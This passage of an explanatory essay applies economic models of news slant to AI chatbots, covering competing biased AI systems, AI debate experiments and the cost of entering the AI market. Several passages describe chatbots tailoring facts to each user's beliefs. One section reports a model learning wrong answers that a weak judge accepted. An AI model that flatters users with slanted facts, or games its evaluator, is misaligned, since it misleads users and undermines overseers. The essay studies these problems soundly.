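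Goldman and Cox's objection does not settle how much truth competition will produce. That depends on what readers want and on whether suppliers have their own reasons to give them something else.

### When suppliers distort the news

The simplest case for competition is statistical. If many sources each report a separate piece of evidence, a rational listener who hears them all will probably end up believing the truth. But Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that this argument requires many sources, which one firm can provide. Ten newspapers that reprint the same wire story give a reader little more evidence than one would, while a monopolist could consult a wide range of sources and summarize them, as reporters, editors and chatbots with search tools do. An economic case for competition therefore has to show that rivalry changes what firms choose to report. Gentzkow and Shapiro find three ways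 it can.

One way competition among news outlets can help the truth come out is by making it harder for governments to suppress a story. In a simplified version of a model by the economists Timothy Besley and Andrea Prat, several outlets have the same damaging story, which would bring in $3 million in revenue, and keeping it quiet is worth $10 million to the government. The government must offer each outlet at least $3 million, however many outlets there are, because an outlet that publishes while the others stay silent gets all the revenue. It can buy off three outlets for $9 million, but four would cost $12 million, which is more than keeping the story quiet is worth.

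Threats, by contrast, can in principle deter any number of outlets at little cost to a government, because a threat that frightens everyone never has to be carried out. Still, competition defeated legal threats in the case of the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. In 1971 the Nixon administration obtained an injunction against *The New York Times*, which had begun printing excerpts. Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the documents, offered them to the three big television networks, which all refused, but *The Washington Post* accepted. While the *Times* was barred from publishing more, the *Post* had an exclusive story and a chance to establish itself as the *Times*'s equal.

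Competition can also help when newspaper owners want to persuade their readers. In the 1870s, most American newspapers had party loyalties. When the *New York Sun* reported that congressmen, most of them Republicans, had taken bribes in the Crédit Mobilier scandal, a Republican paper in Philadelphia declared the whole story false. Readers who bought papers from both parties could work out what had happened. Eventually the Republican papers reported as many of the key facts as the Democratic ones, presumably because their readers would find out anyway. Even people who read only Republican papers learned the truth, though later than others.

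Finally, competition can push outlets to do more reporting. If people have only one newspaper and it misses a story, they may never find out, so the paper can save money on reporting without harming its reputation. If a rival prints the story, the omission becomes embarrassing. Comparing the two papers can also expose inaccurate reports.

These effects require what Gentzkow and Shapiro call competition in the information market. Two firms compete in this market if they cover the same events and at least some people learn what both have reported, whereas they compete in the ordinary product market if customers treat their products as substitutes. *The Boston Globe* and the *Los Angeles Times* had few readers in common in 2008, but a story in one could reach the other's readers through television or word of mouth. A tiny outlet can matter for the same reason. When it seemed that *The New York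 Times* might not publish the Pentagon Papers, its executive editor threatened to print them in the *Vineyard Gazette*, a small paper he owned.

In all these cases, readers want the truth and someone else is keeping it from them. Competition punishes that person by letting readers switch to another source. Its effect is much less clear when readers themselves cause the distortion. Gentzkow and Shapiro argue that the effect depends on why people prefer news that agrees with them. Some enjoy it and will keep reading even if the slant is exposed. Others sincerely think that agreeable sources are more accurate, and a rival source may be able to change their minds. Economists have modeled both kinds of reader.

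### Readers who enjoy agreement

Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, assume that readers dislike slant but also dislike news that contradicts their beliefs. Slant here means choosing details that favor one side. When unemployment rises from 6.1 to 6.3 percent, one newspaper can write "Recession Fears Grow" and quote a gloomy economist, while another can write "Turnaround in Sight" and quote a cheerful one, and neither has to print a false sentence.

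Let d be what the facts indicate, b what the reader believes, and s the slant that the newspaper adds, so that it reports d + s. The reader's displeasure has two parts: χs² for the slant itself, and φ(d + s − b)² for the gap between the report and the reader's belief. Here χ (chi) measures how much the reader dislikes slant, and φ (phi) measures how much the reader dislikes contradiction. Squaring makes large slants and contradictions disproportionately unpleasant.

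The reader's preferred slant minimizes the sum of these costs. Setting its derivative with respect to s to zero gives χs + φ(d + s − b) = 0, and solving for s gives

s = φ(b − d)/(χ + φ).

The report is then a weighted average of the facts and the reader's prior belief. If φ is zero, the reader wants no slant, and as φ grows relative to χ, the report approaches that belief.

Suppose a city has raised its minimum wage. The data indicate that the increase eliminated 2,000 jobs, and a reader believes it eliminated 10,000. Let χ be 3 and φ be 1, so the reader dislikes slant three times as much as contradiction. In thousands of jobs, the preferred slant is 1 × (10 − 2)/(3 + 1) = 2, so the newspaper reports a loss of 4,000 jobs. An honest report would cause displeasure of 64, all from contradiction. The slanted report causes 12 from slant and 36 from contradiction, for a total of 48. Repeating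 the reader's belief would cause 192. This reader cares quite a lot about accuracy but is still happiest with a newspaper that reports twice the true figure.

If everyone in the city shares this belief, a monopolist gives them the slant they prefer and charges as much as they are willing to pay. A second newspaper can compete only on price, because more honest reporting would please readers less. The two papers end up with the same slant, and competition drives the price down to cost, which is zero in the model. Adding more papers changes nothing. Mullainathan and Shleifer suggest foreign news as an example, since readers in one country may share a view of another.

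If φ is zero, a monopolist also reports honestly, because slant would only put readers off. Competition again lowers the price without changing the news. In this model, readers with the same tastes get the accuracy they want with or without competition.

Now suppose readers disagree, with beliefs about the wage rise spread evenly from 10,000 jobs lost to 10,000 jobs gained. If these differences are not too great for one newspaper to serve everyone, a monopolist slants instead toward the middle of the range, which is no effect on jobs. With the same weights as before, it reports a loss of 1,500 jobs. This is still slanted, because moderate readers do not want to change their minds either.

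Two newspapers move apart, and in equilibrium each slants toward a point one and a half times as far from the middle as the most extreme reader on its side. In this example, those points are 15,000 jobs lost and 15,000 gained. The published figures are less extreme because they also reflect the facts, so one paper reports 5,250 jobs lost and the other 2,250 gained.

Competing newspapers go this far because of price. Two similar newspapers have to undercut each other to win the readers in between, while two very different ones can both charge more. If one of them moved to the middle while its rival kept its position, then by Mullainathan and Shleifer's formulas its share of readers would rise from 50 to 62.5 percent, but its price would fall by 37.5 percent and its revenue by about 22 percent. A single owner of two newspapers would also make them different, to suit different readers, but would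 have no reason to go past the most extreme readers.

Someone who reads both newspapers can still get an accurate picture. Mullainathan and Shleifer assume that both papers have the same facts and slant their stories by leaving some out. If one omits facts suggesting that jobs were gained and the other omits facts suggesting they were lost, a person who reads both sees all the facts. This "conscientious reader" gains less from reading both in a city where everyone shares the same beliefs, because both papers omit the same facts. Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that accuracy depends more on readers having different beliefs than on competition as such.

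The conclusion that a conscientious reader can get a more accurate picture by reading both newspapers is more optimistic about readers than the rest of the model, in which most people read one newspaper and competition makes it more slanted. The conclusion also depends on the newspapers slanting their stories by omitting facts. If they invented facts instead, reading both would show that at least one was wrong, but not which.

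### Agreement as a sign of quality

Readers who care only about the truth can also end up with slanted news. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) argues that this happens because readers can't check a report directly, so they judge the source partly by how plausible its reports are. If a newspaper announces that scientists have achieved cold fusion, a sensible reader lowers their opinion of the newspaper.

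Suppose a reader thinks there is a 70 percent chance that a tax cut created jobs. The reader's newspaper is either excellent and always finds the truth, or ordinary and right 80 percent of the time. The reader considers the two equally likely and expects either kind of paper to be honest. The reader would therefore expect an excellent paper to report new jobs 70 percent of the time and an ordinary one to do so 62 percent of the time, because its mistakes make it report the more likely answer less often. By Bayes's rule, a report of new jobs raises the reader's estimate of the chance that the paper is excellent from 50 to 53 percent, while a report of no new jobs lowers it to 44 percent.

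An ordinary newspaper that wants to be trusted therefore has a reason to report new jobs even when its own evidence points the other way. If readers never learn the truth, then in the most informative equilibrium the newspaper suppresses about 21 percent of its contrary findings, just enough to make its reports look like those of an excellent newspaper. Although nobody in this example likes slant, readers get worse information, and the newspaper could earn more if it could commit to honest reporting.

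This kind of slant weakens when readers have another way to learn the facts. A newspaper that tells readers what they expect will look bad if it turns out to be wrong, so if the truth comes out often enough, it does better to report honestly. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore expect little slant in weather forecasts and more in coverage of foreign wars or tax policy, where the truth comes out late if at all. When forecasters give a 20 percent chance of rain, it rains about 20 percent of the time. Local loyalty didn't seem to distort football predictions either. Between 1994 and 2000, sports editors at *The New York Times* picked the Giants more often than average, after allowing for the betting odds, but picked the Jets less often.

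In this model, competition reduces slant because rivals can provide the missing check, but the rivals must be independent. If one company owns all the newspapers and readers judge them by the company's reputation, each paper will confirm whatever the others have printed, and adding more papers does not reduce slant.

When readers are divided, the model allows several outcomes. Two newspapers may each serve one side and slant toward it. But a newspaper whose readers are evenly split has no reason to slant, because any gain with one half is offset by a loss with the other. It does best to report honestly, since the truth may come out.

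To test the effect of competition, Gentzkow and Shapiro compared the speaking time that local television news in 58 markets gave George W. Bush and Al Gore before the 2000 presidential election. Markets with more local news broadcasts divided the time more equally, and one additional broadcaster was associated with a drop of about a third of a standard deviation in their measure of bias. This evidence is suggestive, but it concerns balance rather than accuracy. The number of broadcasters also explained only about 8 percent of the variation between markets, and other differences between cities could account for some of the association.

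The two models sometimes lead to opposite advice. Gentzkow and Shapiro recommended more news outlets in the Middle East to discipline Al Jazeera, the Arabic satellite network. Mullainathan and Shleifer warned that new Western channels would mostly attract people who already sympathized with them, and that Al Jazeera might respond by becoming more extreme. Which view is right depends on whether viewers wanted accuracy or comfort, and surveys showing that people trust like-minded sources are consistent with either motive.

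### Readers or owners?

Both models assume that slant comes from readers. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) tested this in *What Drives Media Slant?* by measuring the slant of 433 American daily newspapers, which accounted for 74 percent of the country's daily circulation.

Gentzkow and Shapiro started with speeches in Congress. In 2005, Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times when discussing the federal tax on inheritances, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. Gentzkow and Shapiro used a computer program to find 1,000 phrases that one party used much more than the other. They estimated how the use of each phrase varied with a politician's ideology, then counted the phrases in each newspaper's news stories to see which politicians the paper most resembled. *The Washington Post* used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax," while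 the more conservative *Washington Times* used it 1.3 times as often.

Newspapers in Republican areas sounded more Republican. Differences in readers' politics explained about 22 percent of the variation in slant between newspapers in the same state, and differences between owners explained about 4 percent, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Once Gentzkow and Shapiro accounted for location, two papers with the same owner were hardly more alike in slant than two chosen at random. Owners' political donations did not predict slant either.

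The 22 percent is a share of all measured variation, including noise in the phrase counts. Gentzkow and Shapiro estimate that 63 percent of the measured variation is noise. If that holds within states, readers' politics explains about three-fifths of the real differences.

Gentzkow and Shapiro checked whether newspapers had shaped their readers' politics instead of the other way around. They used local churchgoing, which predicts how people vote but which newspapers probably do not affect much, and the relationship between readers' politics and newspaper slant remained. They also found that newspapers had a financial reason to cater to readers. A typical paper that moved one standard deviation away from its most profitable slant would lose about 18 percent of its variable profit, although the margin of error was wide. On average, the papers were already close to their most profitable slant.

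These results are evidence against the idea that different views come from different owners, but they are weaker evidence about competition. Few of the newspapers had a rival in the same city, so the study shows that local near-monopolists cater to their readers, but not whether a competitor would make them more or less slanted. The measure compares newspapers with one another, not with a standard of accuracy. It also averages over a year of coverage on many subjects, so it can miss an owner who interferes only on subjects that matter to the business. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite research showing that newspapers whose parent companies stood to gain from the Telecommunications Act of 1996 covered it more favorably.

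### What changes when the supplier is a chatbot

AI developers compete hard for customers, but it is less obvious that they compete in the information market. In 2004, CBS based a story about President Bush's military service on documents that turned out to be unreliable. Conservative bloggers challenged the story and other networks repeated the challenge, so CBS viewers heard about it. A chatbot's wrong answer rarely gets such attention, because usually only one user sees it.

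The reputation model suggests that accuracy will vary by subject. A programmer who runs a chatbot's code often finds out within seconds whether it works. Someone who asks what a tariff did to wages may never learn whether the answer was right, and has little personal reason to check, since one vote rarely decides an election. Competition could therefore make chatbots excellent at programming without stopping them from telling people what they expect to hear about tariffs.

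Developers may also have more freedom than newspaper owners did. The newspaper study suggests that owners mattered little because readers avoided papers whose slant they disliked. Chatbot users choose a whole product, so they may not leave over its slant, which would give developers room for their own views. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, newspapers slant further than their most extreme readers to soften price competition. Free chatbots lack that motive, so if two of them each gave all its users the same answer, either could gain users by moving its answer closer to the other's.

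Unlike a printed newspaper, a chatbot can give each reader a different answer. News organizations could tailor their coverage only crudely. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, CNN displayed a flag prominently on its American channel but soon dropped it from its international one. People later worried that the internet would let readers see only news they agreed with. Chicago Booth's *Truth in Media* describes a study by Gentzkow and Shapiro, which found that most visitors to very liberal or very conservative sites got most of their news from less extreme ones. But those sites showed every visitor the same pages, whereas a chatbot can infer what a user believes from the wording of a question or from earlier conversations and write an answer to match.

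In the minimum wage example, a tailoring system would tell the person who believes the city lost 10,000 jobs that it lost 4,000, and the person who believes it gained 10,000 that it gained 1,000. Both figures are closer to the truth than what the two rival newspapers would print for the same people. On average, though, users would get more slant than from a single newspaper trying to serve everyone.

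Competition would not remove this slant. Each user becomes a separate market with one customer and therefore one belief, and in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, rivals in a market where customers share a belief offer the same slant at a lower price. A chatbot can also agree with each side of a divided audience separately. This removes a protection in the reputation model, where a newspaper with a divided audience stays honest because pleasing one side means offending the other.

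Developers don't have to build such a system, and they can tailor the vocabulary of an answer without changing the facts. Experiments are needed to measure how strongly users reward agreement. But if several systems did tailor their facts, a conscientious reader who asked two of them about the minimum wage would hear about 4,000 lost jobs both times and take the second answer as confirmation of the first. Asking each system for the best case against one's own view might bring out some of the missing facts, but only a person who already suspected that facts were missing would think to do it.

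## When competing AI systems with different biases serve the user well

The news models mostly concern readers who prefer agreeable stories. An AI developer may also have goals of its own, such as selling a sponsor's product or helping a political party, and competition corrects this kind of bias better. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel et al., 2026) proves that under certain conditions a user can do almost as well with several biased AI systems as with one built entirely around the user's interests. This result is the strongest formal case for leaving AI systems to compete, partly because it specifies how the developers' biases have to differ.

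### The model

The user in the model has to choose an action without knowing all the relevant facts. One of the paper's examples is a doctor choosing a treatment. The doctor's payoff, a number between 0 and 1, measures how good each treatment is for each kind of patient. Each AI developer also has its own payoffs for these combinations, which may differ greatly from the doctor's. A drug company that owns a system, for instance, may favor its own drugs. But the systems have information that the doctor lacks, so the doctor does worse by ignoring them.

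The developers move first. Each one commits to a system by fixing how that system will respond at every point in any conversation, much as real developers do when they finish training a model and release it. The doctor learns how the systems behave, decides how to use them and then chooses a treatment. The developers anticipate this. Their choices are in equilibrium if no developer could raise its payoff by changing its system while the others kept theirs.

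Collina and colleagues compare the result with what the doctor would get from a perfectly aligned system, meaning one whose developer has exactly the doctor's goals. No actual developer has to come close to this ideal. Instead, the market as a whole has to meet a condition called market alignment, which requires some weighted average of the developers' goals to come close to the user's goals. Let u be the user's payoff, U₁ to Uₖ the developers' payoffs, and w₁ to wₖ weights that are not negative and sum to 1. The market is aligned with error ε (epsilon) if, for some constant c,

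|w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₖUₖ + c − u| ≤ ε

for every action and every possible state of the facts. The constant makes no practical difference, because adding the same amount to every payoff leaves everyone's preferences unchanged. The user never has to know the weights or calculate the average.

### Why a bad outcome is unstable

The simplest result covers a user who tries all the systems and then picks the best one, as a hospital might before signing a contract. In any equilibrium, the user's expected payoff is at least the payoff from a perfectly aligned system minus 2ε.

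To see why, suppose the doctor's payoff were lower than that. Any developer could then replace its system with the ideal one, and the doctor would switch to it. Because the doctor uses only one system, the outcome would be the same whichever developer did this. Apart from the constant, the weighted average of the developers' payoffs stays within ε of the doctor's payoff. The switch raises the doctor's payoff by more than 2ε, so the average must also rise, even if it was ε too high before and ε too low after. At least one developer's payoff must therefore rise. That developer would gain by offering the ideal system, so the original situation was not an equilibrium.

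Suppose the makers of drugs A and B each offer a doctor an AI system. Half of patients do best on drug A and half on drug B. The right drug is worth 0.7 to the doctor and the wrong one 0.5. Each company values patients' outcomes as the doctor does, but adds 0.2 when the doctor prescribes its own drug and subtracts 0.2 when the doctor prescribes its rival's. With equal weights these biases cancel, so ε is 0 and the doctor gets the full 0.7 in every equilibrium.

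If the doctor starts with a system from company A that recommends drug A for everyone, the doctor's average payoff is 0.6, company A's is 0.8 and company B's is 0.4. If company B then offers an honest system, the doctor switches, half the patients get drug B, and all three payoffs become 0.7, a gain of 0.3 for company B and a loss of 0.1 for company A. Company B would do even better with a system only slightly more honest than company A's, but company A could then win the doctor back in the same way. This competition can stop only when the doctor has nothing more to gain.

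Suppose the doctor can also prescribe nothing, and both companies add 0.2 to the value of every drug but not to the value of prescribing nothing. These biases don't cancel, because both favor drugs. Subtracting a constant of 0.1 leaves the average 0.1 too high for every drug and 0.1 too low for prescribing nothing, and no other constant or set of weights summing to 1 gives a smaller maximum error. So ε is 0.1, and the guarantee falls to 0.2 below the ideal.

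This can hurt patients. Suppose the two drugs are interchangeable. For half the patients, treatment is worth 0.8 and no treatment 0.5. For the other half, treatment is worth 0.5 and no treatment 0.6. If both systems recommend a drug for everyone, the doctor's average payoff is 0.65, compared with 0.70 under honest advice. Neither company will switch to honest advice, because its own payoff would fall from 0.85 to 0.80. Two honest systems would also be an equilibrium, since a company that made its system worse would lose the doctor, but nothing in the model ensures that the companies reach that equilibrium.

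### Why rivalry matters

Economists call this kind of problem Bayesian persuasion. A sender commits to what it will reveal, and a rational receiver acts on it. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced the model in 2011. A single biased sender can be of very little help to the receiver. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies a user who has to guess a series of yes-or-no facts with advice from one AI system whose objective is to get as many "yes" guesses as possible. On average, the user guesses at most one and a half times as many facts correctly as they would from prior knowledge alone. If the facts are independent of one another, the advice doesn't help.

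Economists had already shown that competing senders may have to reveal everything, but under narrower conditions. Ravindran and Cui (2020) assumed that the senders' interests were directly opposed, and their result also needs a receiver with a different best action for every possible state of the facts. Gradwohl and colleagues (2022) assumed that each sender had some chance of sharing the receiver's goals. Market alignment requires neither assumption.

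Having several biased sources may not help a user unless the sources respond to each other. Collina and colleagues show this with a judge who thinks a defendant is guilty with probability two-thirds. The prosecutor wants a conviction and the defense lawyer an acquittal, and their goals add up exactly to the judge's. Suppose each lawyer ignores the other. The prosecutor reveals nothing, since the judge would convict anyway. The defense lawyer presents evidence that always points to innocence when the defendant is innocent, and does so half the time when the defendant is guilty. When the judge sees evidence of innocence, guilt and innocence are equally likely, and the judge acquits. The judge is then wrong in a third of all cases, which is no better than convicting everyone. If the lawyers instead respond to each other, the judge reaches the right verdict every time in every equilibrium.

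### Users who consult every system, and users who make mistakes

In one of the paper's other two theorems, the user consults all the systems before each decision. The user is again guaranteed the ideal payoff minus 2ε, but only if it makes no difference which developer offers the ideal system. This condition holds if the ideal system could teach the doctor the best treatment for each patient, because the doctor would then act on that knowledge whoever supplied it. If the ideal system could only narrow down the options, the doctor's choice might depend on what the other systems added, and the proof would fail.

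The other theorem allows for a user who picks better actions more often than worse ones but doesn't always pick the best. It assumes that the user honestly reports their current beliefs in each round of conversation before choosing an action. It also assumes that the user's information overlaps with the systems', so that each is less useful to someone who already has the other. The guarantee gets weaker with the user's mistakes and with whatever the conversation fails to convey. The second loss shrinks very slowly as the conversation gets longer. For a choice between two actions, the paper's formula requires about 60 trillion rounds to hold the estimation error to 0.1 with a 10 percent chance of failure. This is a worst-case bound, and real conversations may need far fewer rounds, but it gives no assurance about a chat of ten messages.

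### The experiments

Collina and colleagues tested whether a mixture of biased models can resemble a user when no single model does. They had a language model rate 1,000 ethical scenarios from the standpoint of an ordinary person with common sense, then collected ratings under 100 rewordings of the instructions. The best weighted combination of these variants had a mean squared error about 52 percent lower than the best single variant. The "human" in this test was also a model, so the result shows only that variants of a model can jointly imitate that model.

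A second test used real people's average ratings of films. The best combination reduced the error by 71 to 75 percent, depending on whether the weights had to sum to 1. A plain average of the variants did worse than the best single one. The researchers also compared individual Americans' answers to opinion polls with those of nine language models. On the four sets of questions they present, a weighted combination again came closer to people's views than the best single model did.

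These tests support the idea behind market alignment, but they don't measure the ε in the theorem. They report mean squared error, which is an average over many questions, while the theorem's condition as stated limits the largest gap. The proof requires that limit only for outcomes that could occur in equilibrium or under the ideal system, but the tests did not isolate those outcomes. The 100 wordings of one instruction are also a poor substitute for companies with different owners and customers.

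The researchers also used a program to calculate equilibria for three small tables of payoffs, which they had invented or taken from film ratings, with up to five or six developers. No AI systems competed in these simulations. The user's payoff never fell below the guarantee, and in some cases it matched the guarantee, which means that no better general guarantee is possible. In most cases, adding a second developer to a market with one helped the user substantially.

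### How well the assumptions fit AI systems

Users in the model know how well each system will serve them on average, and they draw correct conclusions from what it tells them. A hospital could come close to this by testing systems on old cases with known outcomes, but a voter who asks about tariffs has no such record. The guarantee also concerns the user's goals, which may not include accuracy. If someone enjoys hearing that a tariff worked, a system perfectly aligned with their goals would tell them it did, even if it hadn't.

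The assumption that AI advisers can commit to a policy is also doubtful. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) argues that they cannot do so in a way outsiders can verify, and so uses an older economic model in which advisers make no commitment. In that model, even a small bias makes advice vague. Suppose an adviser knows a number between 0 and 1 and wants the user to overestimate it. If the adviser wants the estimate to be 0.01 too high, it can credibly tell the user only which of at most seven ranges contains the number. If it wants the estimate to be 0.12 too high, it can distinguish only two ranges. Releasing a model with fixed parameters provides some commitment, but a company can still change the model's instructions after a hospital has finished testing it. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of commitment may fit less well as AI systems begin to change over time.

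The developers in the model care about what the doctor prescribes, whether or not the doctor uses their system. Real developers also want subscribers. This alone does not undermine the proof, because a company that won the doctor over with an honest system would also gain a subscription. But developers who care only about subscriptions fail the market alignment condition, because they are indifferent between treatments and no average of their goals resembles the doctor's. Competition for subscriptions could still produce good systems if users recognized them, but *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) found that training models to win over audiences can cause them to misbehave even when they are told to stay truthful.

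The assumption that biases differ may be the hardest to satisfy. Collina and colleagues suggest that market alignment could arise by accident if every developer aims at the user's goals and misses in a random direction. For a doctor with three options and ten kinds of patient, their formula gives 355 developers as enough to bring ε down to 0.1 with 95 percent probability. Fewer might be enough, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. The formula also requires the developers' errors to be independent.

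Errors that developers share do not average out. *SLMJury* (2026) tested AI models as judges of whether answers were correct. The top models shared most of their mistakes, and the best panel of three beat the best single model by only 0.06 percentage points. Developers may also share an interest, as the drug companies did in preferring any drug to none. Every AI company might prefer that people ask a chatbot instead of a librarian or a doctor, and competition among them would not correct that shared bias.

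### Users with different goals

The theorem assumes one user, or many users who want the same thing. A follow-up paper, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), allows users to differ. A version of the guarantee holds for every user if developers can offer each user a different system, but it can fail completely if each developer has to offer everyone the same one.

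Suppose two developers know which investment will pay off, and two investors, Ann and Ben, don't. The first developer would like Ann to know but cares more that Ben doesn't find out, and the second developer has the opposite preferences. If their systems treat everyone alike, telling one investor means telling both, so each developer prefers to say nothing. With personalized systems, the first developer can tell Ann and the second can tell Ben. Personalization also protects existing users when new users join. If systems treat everyone alike, a new user can give a developer a reason to withhold something from everybody, but with personalization the existing users are still guaranteed to be served well.

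Tailoring helps here, unlike in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, because Ann and Ben want only to make good decisions. A developer that tailors its system to them therefore has to make it useful. But the same person may want the truth about an investment and reassurance about a political party.

### Two AI systems before one judge

Most chatbot users hear from one system at a time. In AI debate, by contrast, two models argue opposite sides and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, much as Milton expected Truth to win a fair fight. The debaters are rewarded only for winning, whereas the developers in the market model want to influence what the user does.

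Early experiments gave mixed results. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) recounts. The same year, a team led by Zachary Kenton found little or no benefit when the judge could see all the information. Part of the gain in the first study probably came from debaters quoting evidence the judge could not otherwise get.

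Later experiments looked at judges who start out wrong. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested how debate affects people's judgments of claims about COVID-19. Debate improved accuracy by 15.2 percentage points among people with mainstream beliefs, but by only 4.7 points among skeptics, who were more often wrong to begin with.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. Each side of a debate had three turns of up to 100 words. Reading a debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Talking to a single AI adviser did not raise accuracy, which went from 51.3 to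 48.8 percent.

That comparison is less favorable to debate than it looks. The researchers had the single adviser defend each of the two answers in separate sessions, so a participant who always believed it would have been right about half the time. Hearing an opponent helps when an adviser is that unreliable, but ordinary chatbots are right more often than that on most factual questions. Even after a debate, more than two in five participants chose the wrong answer.

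Combining several people's judgments worked better. When the researchers took votes in small groups and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Letting people discuss the debate with one another brought no further improvement. Another weakness is that judges respond to style as well as evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories, and manipulative styles of argument shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side using them, whether or not that side was right.

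AI judges benefited less consistently. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. The accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though that drop could be due to chance. An experiment by Elasky and colleagues helps explain such differences. One model proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem, a second criticized it and a weaker model judged it. The critic helped in three of five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarizing it. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. Someone who wants to check a chatbot's answer might therefore get most of the benefit by asking another system for one critique, provided that system is good at spotting errors and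 the user checks the critique.

Using debate in training can also change how a model behaves. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging its answers. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its scores rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic largely prevented this, and peak accuracy was about 2 percentage points higher. But in early trials, the critic won almost every time by writing at great length, because the judge favored longer criticism. The competition rewarded correct answers only after the researchers limited the critic to 150 words.

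## Who can enter the market for AI systems

In one of Collina and colleagues' examples, 355 developers with independent errors were enough for their biases to nearly cancel. People choosing a chatbot have only a handful of leading developers to pick from. How many more can enter the market depends on what they try to build. A newcomer can train a leading model from scratch, adapt an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters its developer has published), or build a product on a model that another company runs. Training a leading model takes billions of dollars. The other two routes can cost a few hundred, but they give the newcomer less control over what its system tells people.

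### Training a leading model

A developer that does its own pretraining and post-training has the most control over what its system says. Someone who thinks existing chatbots neglect Islamic law or Austrian economics can correct that from pretraining onward. The model will still have traits that nobody chose, but it won't be built on another company's decisions.

The largest cost is computing. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* that Colossus 2, the largest AI data center operating in September, had 946 megawatts of computing equipment. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, told investors in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt (1,000-megawatt) AI data center costs $50 billion to $60 billion. A newcomer can rent chips instead, but the largest providers are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which also sell AI systems.

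Staff are expensive too. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Investors also have to tolerate losses for years. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and still had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

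A developer also has to reach users. Google paid Apple an estimated $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in the Safari browser (Vaheesan, 2026, *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*). That payment was for search, but it suggests how much a good position on a phone is worth. Meta can offer its assistant to more than a billion people who already use its apps, while a newcomer has no such audience, even if its system is more accurate.

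These costs favor concentration. In *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, Frazier (2026) puts OpenAI's share of the consumer market at about 60 percent and argues that the industry will tend toward a few firms as long as progress depends on more data, chips, energy and talent. He wants governments to release more data, pay for shared research and build public computing centers, as California and New York have begun to do. These measures would help universities and startups, though Frazier concedes that the public data may not match the leading firms' data.

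### Adapting an open-weight model

A newcomer can skip pretraining by downloading an open-weight model and training it further on examples of the desired answers. The best open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese and some months behind the leading closed ones.

Changing the opinions a model expresses can cost very little. In 2023 David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, spent less than $300 to make RightWingGPT, which gave conservative answers to political questions. He used OpenAI's paid service for adapting its models, but the technique is much the same for open-weight models. In 2025 the search company Perplexity adapted R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that avoided subjects the Chinese government censors. Perplexity had experts list about 300 such subjects, collected 40,000 prompts about them, trained the model to answer, and published the result as R1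 1776.

Anyone who adapts an open-weight model then has to run it. The largest models need several expensive chips, which the adapter can rent by the hour. Hosting companies will also run popular models for a fee per use. Reaching users is no easier for the adapter than for a company that trained its own model.

A group that adapts an existing model has strong control over how it handles the questions the group thinks about, and much weaker control over the rest. If a libertarian group trains a model on its views about taxes and drug laws, the model may still answer questions about nuclear power as the original model did. The group also can't easily add knowledge that the pretraining text lacked. A few thousand examples may teach a model to sound like a member of a small church without teaching it the church's history, though giving it access to the church's own documents would help. And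 the group depends on another developer to keep publishing good models, which no developer has to do.

### Building on another company's model

The easiest way to enter the market is to pay a developer for each use of its model, write instructions for the model and choose documents for it to draw on. Trump Media, which owns the social network Truth Social, took this route in August 2025 when it launched Truth Search AI on Perplexity's technology. Perplexity lets business customers restrict which websites its system searches, so they can change the sources behind its answers without training a model.

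A product built on another company's model can have a distinctive voice and draw on unusual sources. But the supplier still decides how the model weighs those sources, which requests it refuses and how much it costs. The supplier can also replace the model with a version that follows the same instructions differently, and may sell a competing chatbot. A newcomer can protect itself by switching suppliers if another supplier's model is good enough and that supplier's terms allow the product.

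### Why chatbots need a search engine

The legal scholar Maurice Stucke argues in *AI, Antitrust, and the Marketplace of Ideas* that even the largest AI developers may depend on a competitor to answer questions about the news. He draws on evidence from the federal government's antitrust case against Google over internet search.

A model's knowledge stops at the date its training data ends. A developer could keep retraining the model, but that is slow and expensive, so AI products base their answers on search results instead. Judge Amit Mehta, who heard the Google case, found that these products treat the results as fact, so poor results produce poor answers.

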